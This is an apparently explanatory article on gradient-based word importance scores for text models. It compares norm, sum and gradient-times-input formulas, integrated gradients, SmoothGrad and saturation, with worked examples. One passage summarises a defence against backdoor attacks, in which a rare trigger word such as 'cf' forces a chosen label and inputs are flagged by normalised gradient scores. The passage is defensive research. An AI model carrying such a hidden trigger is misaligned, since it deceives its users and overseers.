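# Gradient-based importance scores for text models and their use as training penalties

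## What an input gradient says about a text model

An input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input. For a model that classifies text, it measures how the output would respond to a slight change in the numbers that represent a word. Researchers turn these gradients into importance scores, which are intended to show how much each word matters to a prediction. They also use the gradients in training, by adding a penalty to the quantity being minimised when the model depends on the wrong words or neglects the right ones. Both uses rely on an approximation that is accurate only for very small changes. Much of the difficulty in the subject arises because replacing one word with another is not a very small change.

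### From words to a loss

A text classifier assigns a label, such as positive or negative, to a text such as a film review. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. Training adjusts these numbers together with the model's other parameters. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) used 10 numbers for each of 29,493 words. Present-day models use hundreds or thousands per token.

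After the lookup, a text of $n$ tokens has become $n$ vectors, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and everything above that point is arithmetic on vectors. The layers of the network mix them into what Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call higher-level representations, and the last layer computes one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, $S_c$ for class $c$. They can take any value, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

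$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

With a logit of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.88. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which is 0.13 here if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over many labelled texts.

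One can differentiate the logit, the probability or the loss, and the early authors made different choices. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took the probability, Denil and colleagues the loss. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the logit. They gave their reason in connection with a sister technique, which generates an image that maximises a class: a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. The choice also affects scale. For two classes the chain rule gives

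$$\nabla P_1 = P_1 (1 - P_1)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

The factor in front is 0.11 when the model assigns its prediction a probability of 88%, and 0.01 when it assigns 99%. The factor is the same for every token within a text, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does matter when gradients are compared between texts or added up over a training set.

### What the gradient predicts

Fix a trained model, one text and one class $c$. The input gradient of token $i$ is

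$$g_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

which is a vector of $d$ partial derivatives, one for each number in the token's embedding. (Ordinary training steps use the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, and hold the text fixed.)

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the idea with a model simple enough for the gradient to tell the whole story. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $S_c = w \cdot x + b$, then the gradient is just the vector of weights. It is the same at every input, and a large weight marks an influential input. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any particular input a weighted sum approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion. If the embedding of token $i$ moves by a small vector $\delta$ while the other tokens stay put, then

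$$S_c(x_1, \dots, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_n) \approx S_c(x_1, \dots, x_n) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient for some token were (0.8, −0.3). Moving the embedding by (0.01, 0.02) should raise the logit by 0.008 − 0.006 = 0.002. In a smooth network, the error in this prediction shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step roughly quarters the error. The expansion doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a large step.

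The direction of $g_i$ is the move that raises the score fastest, and its length is the rate of increase, but both describe only a single point. The word "hate" has different gradients in different sentences because the layers above combine it with different neighbours. A word can also contribute to the score when its gradient is zero, since a zero gradient means only that tiny moves do nothing. Baehrens and colleagues encountered this problem with their own method in an example with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster has its own class. The horizontal position alone decides the class, yet the gradient vanishes at the centre of the middle cluster because the probability peaks there.

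The method became popular partly because it needs little computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, starts from one output number and works backwards through the layers, multiplying by the local derivatives of each. Because the paths from all the tokens run through the same layers and share intermediate results, a single backward pass gives the derivative of that output with respect to every embedding. The obvious alternative is to blank out one token at a time and measure how the output changes, which takes $n + 1$ forward passes for a text of $n$ tokens (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). For a review of 200 tokens, that is 201 forward passes, compared with one forward and one backward pass for the gradient.

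### Why words are harder than measurements

Baehrens and colleagues worked with data in which each input number had a meaning on its own. In their main application, they trained a classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, describing each compound by how often it contains each of 142 molecular substructures. They computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. A chemist can read through such a list line by line. Counts are whole numbers, so an infinitesimal change is impossible here too, but adding one copy of a substructure still changes a single, named input.

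Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) that the basic unit of text is the whole word vector, whereas in an image it is the single pixel. Their sentiment models used 60 numbers per word. Some dimensions shifted fairly consistently under negation, but a partial derivative for dimension 37 of "hate" still can't be interpreted by itself. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that the methods give one score per embedding dimension, while most users want one per word. Getting a single score requires a rule for collapsing the gradient vector, such as taking its length or its dot product with the embedding, and different rules can rank the same words differently.

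The other difficulty is that the vocabulary is a finite set of separate points in embedding space. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large derivative as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. This makes sense for pixels, because their brightness can change slightly. Denil and colleagues applied the same interpretation to words almost unchanged, and the later *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) does too. But a writer can't change "hate" by a tiny amount, only delete it or replace it with another word, such as "dislike". Either edit moves the embedding by a fixed distance that may be far too large for the Taylor expansion to be accurate. A word's importance score is therefore an extrapolation from the slope at one point to the effect of the word's presence.

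Li and colleagues report a case where the extrapolation fails. They trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences with sentiment labels for every phrase, and computed gradients for short test sentences. On "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest gradients at "hate". On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network, a plain recurrent one, had large gradients only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When the researchers fed it the second clause alone, it classified that clause as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have made the difference, even though its gradients were small. This single example from one weak network shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives are only a rough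 approximation to a word's contribution.

### Faithful scores and plausible scores

People noticed that failure because the heatmap looked wrong. A heatmap that looks right is more dangerous because nobody thinks to check it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction.

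The plausibility of importance scores can be measured against a rationale, the words that people mark as justifying the label they gave a text. A list of telling words can replace the annotator's marks. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, supplies human rationales for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. Scores are plausible, in this narrower sense, when they are high on the rationale and low elsewhere, whether or not the model uses those words.

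A person deciding whether the sentence "The church holds its next service on May 13" came from a Christian or an atheist internet discussion group would mark "church" and "service" as important. If a classifier had learned only that the number 13 is common in the Christian posts of its training set, a faithful score would put all the weight on "13", while a score that put it on "church" and "service" would be plausible but wrong. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) report a milder case in *Right for the Right Reasons*, where they trained a 94% accurate model on posts from two such groups. For one post, input gradients tied "church" and "service" to Christianity, but they also tied "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism. LIME, a slower method that fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of a text, picked out the same words.

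Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human rationales, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does a measurable benefit to users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, though every highlight was unfaithful. The harm from unfaithful explanations is easiest to see in court, where a judge might mistake a convincing one for the model's real grounds for a reoffending forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg do not ask for perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models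 and which inputs, rather than keep producing single counterexamples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still keeps the two properties separate and adds a third, whether the explanation helps its user.

### Reading a model and shaping one

Which property matters depends on how the gradients are used. One use is to interpret a trained model. Bastings and Filippova argue that the typical user is a developer who wants to understand the model and perhaps fix it. They argue that this developer needs faithfulness far more than plausibility, because the model may not work the way people expect.

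The other use is to shape a model while it trains. Ross and colleagues motivate it with a system, described by Caruana and others, that estimated the risk to pneumonia patients so that hospitals could decide whom to treat first. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, but using it to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. A shortcut is a feature like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. A doctor can name the input, and training can reduce its gradient through a penalty added to the loss, because the gradient depends on the model's parameters. Ross and colleagues state the premise that if explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. But a penalty that pulls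 scores towards human rationales is designed to make the scores more plausible, and it might do so without changing which words the model relies on.

The use of gradients as explanations goes back to older work on sensitivity analysis, but Baehrens and colleagues gave the idea its general form for single predictions of any classifier in a 2010 journal paper. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to deep image networks in 2013. Their heatmaps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on marked object positions. A year later, Denil and colleagues used gradients to pick the most important sentences from film reviews. A separate word-count classifier reached 83.04% accuracy on full reviews, 82.84% on the top-ranked fifth of their sentences and 73.20% on a random fifth. The chosen sentences evidently contained the information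 needed to predict the label, but a test on a second model cannot show that the first one had used them. In 2016, Li and colleagues applied gradients to individual words in sentiment models and in a network that reproduces its input sentence. Since then, Sun notes, researchers have adapted such scores to decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time. For these models, the gradient can be taken of the next token's logit instead of a class logit.

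## Turning a gradient vector into one score per token

Researchers use at least six formulas to reduce a token's gradient vector to a single score, and two of them often share a name.

### Six formulas and an example

Let $g_{ij}$ be the $j$-th number in the gradient of token $i$, and $x_{ij}$ the matching number in its embedding. The simplest scores measure the size of the gradient:

$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |g_{ij}| \qquad\qquad \|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^2}$$

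The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components, and the L2 norm is the vector's Euclidean length. Compared with the L2 norm, the L1 norm gives relatively higher scores to gradients spread over many dimensions. For example, (1, 1) scores higher than (1.6, 0) on the L1 norm (2 against 1.6) but lower on the L2 norm (1.41 against 1.6). Some papers divide the L1 norm by $d$ and report the mean absolute value, a version that *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) describes. This doesn't change the ranking, because $d$ is the same for every token in a model.

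A plain sum over the dimensions, $\sum_j g_{ij}$, keeps the signs. So does gradient-times-input, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

The last score multiplies the two vectors number by number, as the dot product does, but then takes the length of the result instead of adding it up:

$$\|g_i \odot x_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (g_{ij}\, x_{ij})^2}$$

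*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) calls this norm gradient × input, the same name Bastings and Filippova use for the dot product. The two scores can differ greatly. If the products in two dimensions are 2 and −2, the dot product is 0 and the norm is 2.83.

Only the plain sum and the dot product are signed. The other four scores can show that a token matters, but not whether it counts for or against the class.

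Take three tokens with two-number embeddings. Token A has embedding (3, 0) and gradient (0.5, 0), B has embedding (0, 0.5) and gradient (2, 1), and C has embedding (−2, 1) and gradient (−1, 0.5). For C, the L2 norm is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} = 1.12$, the plain sum is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the dot product is (−1)(−2) + (0.5)(1) = 2.5. The same arithmetic for all three tokens gives:

| Score | Signed | A | B | C | Order |
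|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | no | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | B, C, A |
| L2 norm | no | 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.12 | B, C, A |
| Mean absolute value | no | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | B, C, A |
| Plain sum | yes | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | B, A, C |
| Gradient-times-input (dot product) | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | C, A, B |
| L2 norm of the elementwise product | no | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.06 | C, A, B |

B ranks first by L2 norm but last by dot product. The identity $g \cdot x = \|g\|_2 \|x\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, explains why. B has by far the longest gradient, but its embedding is only 0.5 long and lies 63 degrees away from the gradient. C's gradient is half as long as B's, but its embedding has length 2.24 and points in the same direction as its gradient, so C has the largest dot product of the three. The plain sum, however, gives C a negative score.

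### Sensitivity and contribution

Both rankings are valid, because the L2 norm measures sensitivity and the dot product measures contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the token's embedding changed slightly, and contribution is how much the current token adds to the output. Bastings and Filippova recommend distinguishing the two, following earlier work by Ancona and others. They point out that a model can be very sensitive at a position even when the word there contributed little to the prediction. They call contribution "saliency", which is confusing because many other papers use that word for the gradient norm.

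In a linear model the distinction is exact. Suppose a classifier scores film reviews by counting words, and gives the count of "awful" a weight of −4. The derivative with respect to that count is −4 in every review, including those that never use the word. Weight times count is 0 in a review without "awful" and −8 in a review that uses it twice. The same holds for a linear model on embeddings:

$$S = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot x_i$$

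Here the gradient for token $i$ is $w_i$, so gradient-times-input is $w_i \cdot x_i$, the term that the token adds to the score. These terms and the constant $b$ add up to $S$, and replacing $x_i$ with the zero vector lowers the score by exactly $w_i \cdot x_i$. The gradient norm $\|w_i\|_2$ doesn't depend on the embedding $x_i$.

In a deep network the dot product is only an estimate of the contribution. Setting $\delta = -x_i$ in the Taylor expansion gives

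$$S(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - S(x_1, \dots, 0, \dots, x_n) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

The estimate can be rough because the step is so large, but the dot product gives the exact local rate at which the output changes as the embedding stretches or shrinks. Shrinking one embedding in the example by 1% would lower the output by about 0.025 for C, 0.015 for A or 0.005 for B.

The L2 norm is exact in the same local sense. A step of small length $\varepsilon$ can raise the output by at most $\varepsilon \|g_i\|_2$. For example, a step of length 0.01 could raise the output by at most 0.022 at B, 0.011 at C and 0.005 at A. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound for language models and uses it to define a token's influence. The L1 norm gives the corresponding maximum when each of the $d$ numbers can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. In both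 cases, the direction that raises the output most may not lead towards any real word.

### Rotating the embedding space

The plain sum is harder to justify. It equals the dot product of the gradient with the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so it is the directional derivative along that vector, the rate at which the output changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount. Nothing about language makes that direction special. Rotating the embedding space can change the sum, even when the first layer undoes the rotation and every prediction stays the same.

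Let $R$ be the rotation matrix, so that each embedding $x$ becomes $Rx$. By the chain rule each gradient $g$ becomes $Rg$, and then

$$(Rg) \cdot (Rx) = g \cdot x \qquad \|Rg\|_2 = \|g\|_2 \qquad \mathbf{1} \cdot (Rg) = (R^\top \mathbf{1}) \cdot g$$

The dot product and the L2 norm stay the same. The plain sum becomes the derivative of the original model along a different direction, $R^\top \mathbf{1}$.

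In the example, a quarter turn clockwise sends $(a, b)$ to $(b, -a)$. The gradients of A, B and C become (0, −0.5), (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), with sums of −0.5, −1 and 1.5. This reverses their order from B, A, C to C, A, B, even though the model's predictions are the same. A quarter turn doesn't change the L1 norm or the norm of the elementwise product, because it only swaps the axes and flips a sign, but other rotations change both norms. An eighth of a turn changes the elementwise score from 1.5, 0.5 and 2.06 to 1.06, 0.79 and 2.26.

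In some models, the plain sum is uninformative. BERT, a widely used network for text classification, applies layer normalisation right after it looks up the embeddings, and this step subtracts from each vector the average of its own numbers. Adding the same amount to every number in a word embedding therefore has no effect on anything that follows. The plain sum of the gradient at the word embedding is the derivative along the all-ones vector, so it is zero for every token, apart from rounding error.

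### Which output to differentiate

Every one of these scores also depends on the output that the researcher differentiates. For the log-probability of class $c$, the softmax formula gives

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of that class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. The subtraction removes changes shared equally by every logit, which don't affect the probabilities. If the word "film" raised the positive and negative logits equally, it could have a large gradient on the positive logit but would have none on the log-probability. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have different logit gradients.

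The cross-entropy loss for class $c$ is $-\log P_c$, so its gradient has the same norm as the gradient of the log-probability but the opposite sign. Readers therefore need to know which of the two a paper used to interpret signed scores. They also need to know which class was used. A loss normally refers to the true label, but *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025), for example, differentiates the logit of the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, these two choices give scores for different classes.

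A language model picks its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and explaining why it preferred one token to all the others can mix separate reasons together. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* gives the example of a model that continues "At the polling station people" with "vote". The verb is plural because of "people", and it is a verb like "vote" rather than "sing" because of "polling station". The gradient for "vote" combines both reasons. To isolate grammatical number, the researchers replaced the last layer of their models with a small one trained only to predict singular or plural.

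A cheaper way to isolate one reason is to differentiate the difference between two candidates, here "vote" and "votes". For single tokens $a$ and $b$ the softmax denominators cancel, so that

$$\log P_a - \log P_b = S_a - S_b$$

and a word that raises both candidates equally gets a score of zero. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, apply the idea to whole responses. They subtract the log-probability of an undesirable answer, such as a toxic one, from that of a desirable answer to the same prompt. Tokens with positive scores then favour the good answer and tokens with negative scores the bad one. On questions about common falsehoods, masking the most negative tokens increased two models' preference for the truthful answer, and masking the most positive ones reduced it. The method goes on to use both groups to adjust the model's internal activations, so an unsigned score would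 have been useless to it.

At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues look for the tokens that influence the whole distribution over next tokens. They find the direction in which a small change to the model's final hidden vector changes the distribution most, then take the L2 norm of the gradient along that direction. This still needs only one backward pass. They can't use the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the distance between the original distribution and a perturbed one, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every token.

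Their example is a model translating Dante. The model is nearly certain that "mondo" should become "world", and the score traces the prediction to that one Italian word. When a longer phrase has no word-by-word equivalent, the model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens, each of which would begin a different phrasing. Picking the logit of any one of them would be arbitrary. The score for the whole distribution points to several words of the source phrase.

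### Normalising within a sentence

The scale of raw scores varies from text to text, so many researchers rescale them within each sentence. Dividing the L2 norms in the example by their total gives shares of 0.13 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.29 for C. Shares tend to be smaller in longer sentences because they always sum to 1. Dividing by the sentence's mean instead avoids this, so a score of 1 is average for a sentence of any length.

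Das and colleagues divide gradient norms by the mean in a defence against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to output a chosen label whenever the input contains a rare trigger word, such as "cf". They expect the trigger to dominate the gradients of its sentence. They multiply each token's normalised gradient norm by a measure of how much attention the model pays to the token, and take the largest product as the sentence's score. They then flag inputs that score above a threshold set using clean sentences, which only works if scores from different sentences are on the same scale.

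If two tokens contribute 3 and −2.9, dividing by their total of 0.1 produces 30 and −29, so it is safer to divide signed scores by the sum of their absolute values. Any such rescaling discards the overall size of the scores. A sentence with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001 ends up with the same rescaled scores as one with 1, 2 and 1, and a reader can no longer tell that no word in the first sentence had much effect.

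### Averages of many gradients

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad replace the single gradient with an average of gradients at several points. Integrated gradients starts from a reference input $b$, for example all zero vectors, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. With $m$ steps, Bastings and Filippova write the score of token $i$ as

$$\left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} S_c\!\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)\right] \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

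Integrated gradients is meant to deal with saturation, where the gradient at the real input is close to zero even though the token has affected the output. All the tokens move together along the line from the reference input to the real input, so one set of $m$ forward and backward passes gives the scores for the whole text. With a zero reference input, the formula reduces to gradient-times-input when $m = 1$. If the model is also linear, the two agree for any $m$ because the gradient is the same everywhere on the line.

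A function of one number shows how extra steps improve accuracy. Let the output be $x^2$, the input 3 and the reference 0, so that the output rises by 9 along the path. Gradient-times-input gives 6 × 3 = 18, twice the true change. Integrated gradients gives 10.8 with 5 steps and 9.09 with 100, and approaches 9 as $m$ grows. (Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint of each step would give exactly 9 here, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of steps.) *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* used 100 steps. Nguyen and colleagues used 5 in their experiments on language models, and say 5 to 20 are enough for their purpose.

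Many papers sum integrated gradients over the embedding dimensions. The integrated gradient of each dimension already contains the factor $x_{ij} - b_{ij}$, so the sum is a dot product. Unlike the plain sum of the gradient, it stays the same under rotation if the reference input rotates too.

SmoothGrad stays near the real input. It adds random noise to the embeddings $N$ times and averages the gradients:

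$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_i} S_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A single gradient can reflect small local irregularities in the network, which averaging is meant to smooth out. Averaging $N$ gradients takes $N$ forward and backward passes, and *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* uses $N = 30$. The result is still a vector for each token, so the researcher must choose a norm or a dot product to reduce it to one score.

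### How the formulas compare on real models

In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) compared three of the formulas on documents labelled by a rule they had written. They assembled 50,000 documents from sentences in hospital records, along with 20,000 that mentioned none of the relevant terms. A document counted as septic if it contained unnegated mentions of an infection and at least two signs of inflammation. The correct answer for each document was the list of terms that decided its label, including negation words. They ranked the words by the absolute value of their scores and checked how many of the top words were on that list.

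For three recurrent classifiers with accuracies between 92% and 95.5%, the dot product recovered 35.4%, 50.2% and 36.1% of the deciding terms. The L2 norm recovered 23.7%, 38.2% and 26.5%, and the plain sum 21.5%, 33.5% and 25.1%. In one closely examined document, the sum and the dot product often had opposite signs for the same word, and only the dot product's signs fitted the labelling rule. The ranking is clear, but the low percentages are hard to interpret because the classifiers may have reached their accuracy without using all the deciding terms. In that case, even a perfect importance score would have missed some of them.

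The dot product does much worse in an experiment from *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022). The models classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zaman and Belinkov reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to inputs that mean the same. They scored the words of English sentences and of their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, matched up the words, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. In a separate test on English sentences, they measured how well the scores agreed with words that people had highlighted.

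Their results cover nearly all of the formulas. They list the plain mean under guided backpropagation, a method that alters the backward pass only at one type of unit (the ReLU). Their models, BERT and its relatives, don't use that unit, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient, and its L2 results are indeed identical to those of the plain gradient norm. These are the figures when the output is the score of the predicted class:

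| Reduction | Correlation between translations | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.568 | 0.653 |
| L2 norm | 0.566 | 0.653 |
| Plain mean of the gradient | 0.003 | 0.413 |
| Dot product, divided by $d$ | 0.059 | 0.395 |
| L2 norm of the elementwise product | 0.720 | 0.651 |

Researchers use the name "gradient × input" for both the dot product and the elementwise norm, which are at opposite ends of the first column if the plain mean is excluded. A paper that reports results for "gradient × input" without giving the formula therefore omits the most important detail. Using the loss as the output instead changed the results much less, raising the dot product's correlation from 0.059 to 0.076 and the elementwise norm's from 0.7202 to 0.7208.

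The plain mean's correlation of almost zero would be expected if layer normalisation had reduced the mean to rounding error. Layer normalisation may also have hurt the dot product, which measures the effect of stretching an embedding, because rescaling each vector removes much of that effect. The comparison with human highlights puts signed scores at a further disadvantage because it ranks them with their signs. A word that counts strongly against the predicted class therefore comes last, even if a person would highlight it.

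Zaman and Belinkov also tested a score that uses no gradient, the L2 norm of the activations in one layer of the network, and it reached a correlation of 0.697, nearly as high as the 0.720. A score can therefore agree across translations because it reflects stable properties of the words, regardless of how much they affected the prediction. The elementwise product includes the embedding, which may be why it does better on this test than the gradient alone.

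Some tests require a signed score. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb or between pronouns of different gender, and a score passes if it is higher on the nouns that support the choice than on those that conflict with it. The study compared the dot product with a vector norm on three network types and four datasets. With ordinary gradients, the norm passed more often in 8 of the 12 combinations, even though it has no sign. With SmoothGrad, however, the dot product's pass rate for a transformer on sentences from a newspaper corpus rose from 55% to 84%, while the norm's went from 60% to 59%. SmoothGrad's averaging evidently made the signs more reliable, which would help the dot product but not the norm.

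### What recent work uses

There is no standard formula, and papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly choose one according to whether they need to know if a token supports or opposes the prediction. Liu and colleagues and Das and colleagues use the L2 norm because they want to find tokens with a strong effect in either direction. Signed scores are common where evidence can conflict. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) use the dot product on cancer pathology reports, giving positive scores to words that support the predicted tumour type and negative scores to words that oppose it. They had used LIME in earlier work, but getting stable results on such long reports took too much computation. The dot product needs less, so they could explain about 13,000 reports for each of two cancer types and look for patterns in the errors. These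 errors included reports with conflicting evidence and reports whose official label didn't match the text.

*ABLE* (2026) also uses the dot product, partly because it needs just one forward and backward pass per sample. It scores every token of a multiple-choice question against the total log-probability of each answer option, then concatenates the scores into a long vector that characterises the language model.

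*GBC* (2026) tries both kinds of score on systems in which several language-model agents pass text to one another. To measure how strongly one agent's output depends on another's, it computes either the L1 norm or the dot product for each token, then takes the mean or the maximum over the tokens. Because dot products are signed, their maximum ignores any token with a strong negative effect. The formula differentiates the product of the output words' probabilities rather than the sum of their logarithms. This multiplies every gradient by that product, which is about 0.001 for ten words with a probability of 0.5 each. The product changes with output length, and this can easily outweigh the difference that the score is supposed to measure.

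## Where the formulas go wrong

Some failures of importance scores come from the formulas, whatever the training data. Each has a usual fix, but some fixes bring back a problem that another fix solves.

### Saturation

Suppose a single word decides whether a review is positive. Let $t$ measure how much of the word is present, from 0 for the zero vector to 1 for the real embedding, and let the positive logit be $5t$ and the negative logit 0. The probability of the positive class is then a sigmoid function:

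$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5t}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = 5P(1-P)$$

The word raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.993. But at $t = 1$ the sigmoid's slope $P(1-P)$ is only about 0.007, so gradient-times-input comes to 0.033, a fifteenth of the true increase of 0.493. Integrated gradients is meant to address this saturation.

Differentiating the logit removes the factor $P(1-P)$, which in any case doesn't affect the ranking within a text. Saturation inside the network does more harm because it can hit some words and spare others. The smallest example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who introduced integrated gradients. It uses the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

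$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is every score built from that one gradient, although $x$ produces the whole output.

A version with two inputs is closer to text. Let $f(a, b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ detect a bad review, where $a = 1$ if it contains "awful" and $b = 1$ if it contains "dreadful". Either word is enough, so when both are present the gradient is zero for each. Deleting one of them changes nothing either, which means that the slower method of blanking out one token at a time fails here too. Integrated gradients does better. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises during the first half and is flat during the second, so each word has an average gradient of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the total change, a property called completeness:

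$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S(x) - S(b)$$

Here $b$ is the reference input. For a sufficiently smooth function, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, but a computer only approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated it to within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output and add steps if the two differ.

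Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. On the flat, saturated part of the path, the scores must add up to nearly zero, but they can still be large positive and negative numbers that cancel. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) computed separate scores from the saturated and unsaturated parts of the path for an image network. The saturated scores gave visibly noisier heatmaps, and the full integrated gradients resembled them more than the unsaturated scores. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) therefore concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes, and *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the reference input.

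Changing the path changes the scores, and completeness holds for every path, so it can't be used to decide which scores are right. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller number. Another method switches the inputs on one after the other, averages over both orders, and credits each input with half the change. The researchers concede that preferring one answer seems subjective.

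DeepLIFT, the method of *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), avoids the path. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers, so a word can receive a score even where the gradient is zero. The drawback is that the scores depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

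$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1), with a zero reference, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the left network but 2 and −1 for the right one. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

### The hidden reference input

Gradient-times-input uses the zero vector as its reference, although the formula doesn't mention one. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the score as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input becomes zero. A zero vector may not represent missing information in a given model.

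Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, expose the problem by shifting every input by a constant vector $m$ and cancelling the shift in the first layer's bias:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, so that the output is 1. If we subtract 1 from both inputs and raise the bias to 1 to compensate, the output is still 1 and the gradient is still $(2, -1)$, but the elementwise products of gradient and input change from $(2, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$. The whole output now comes from the bias, which is not attributed to any input.

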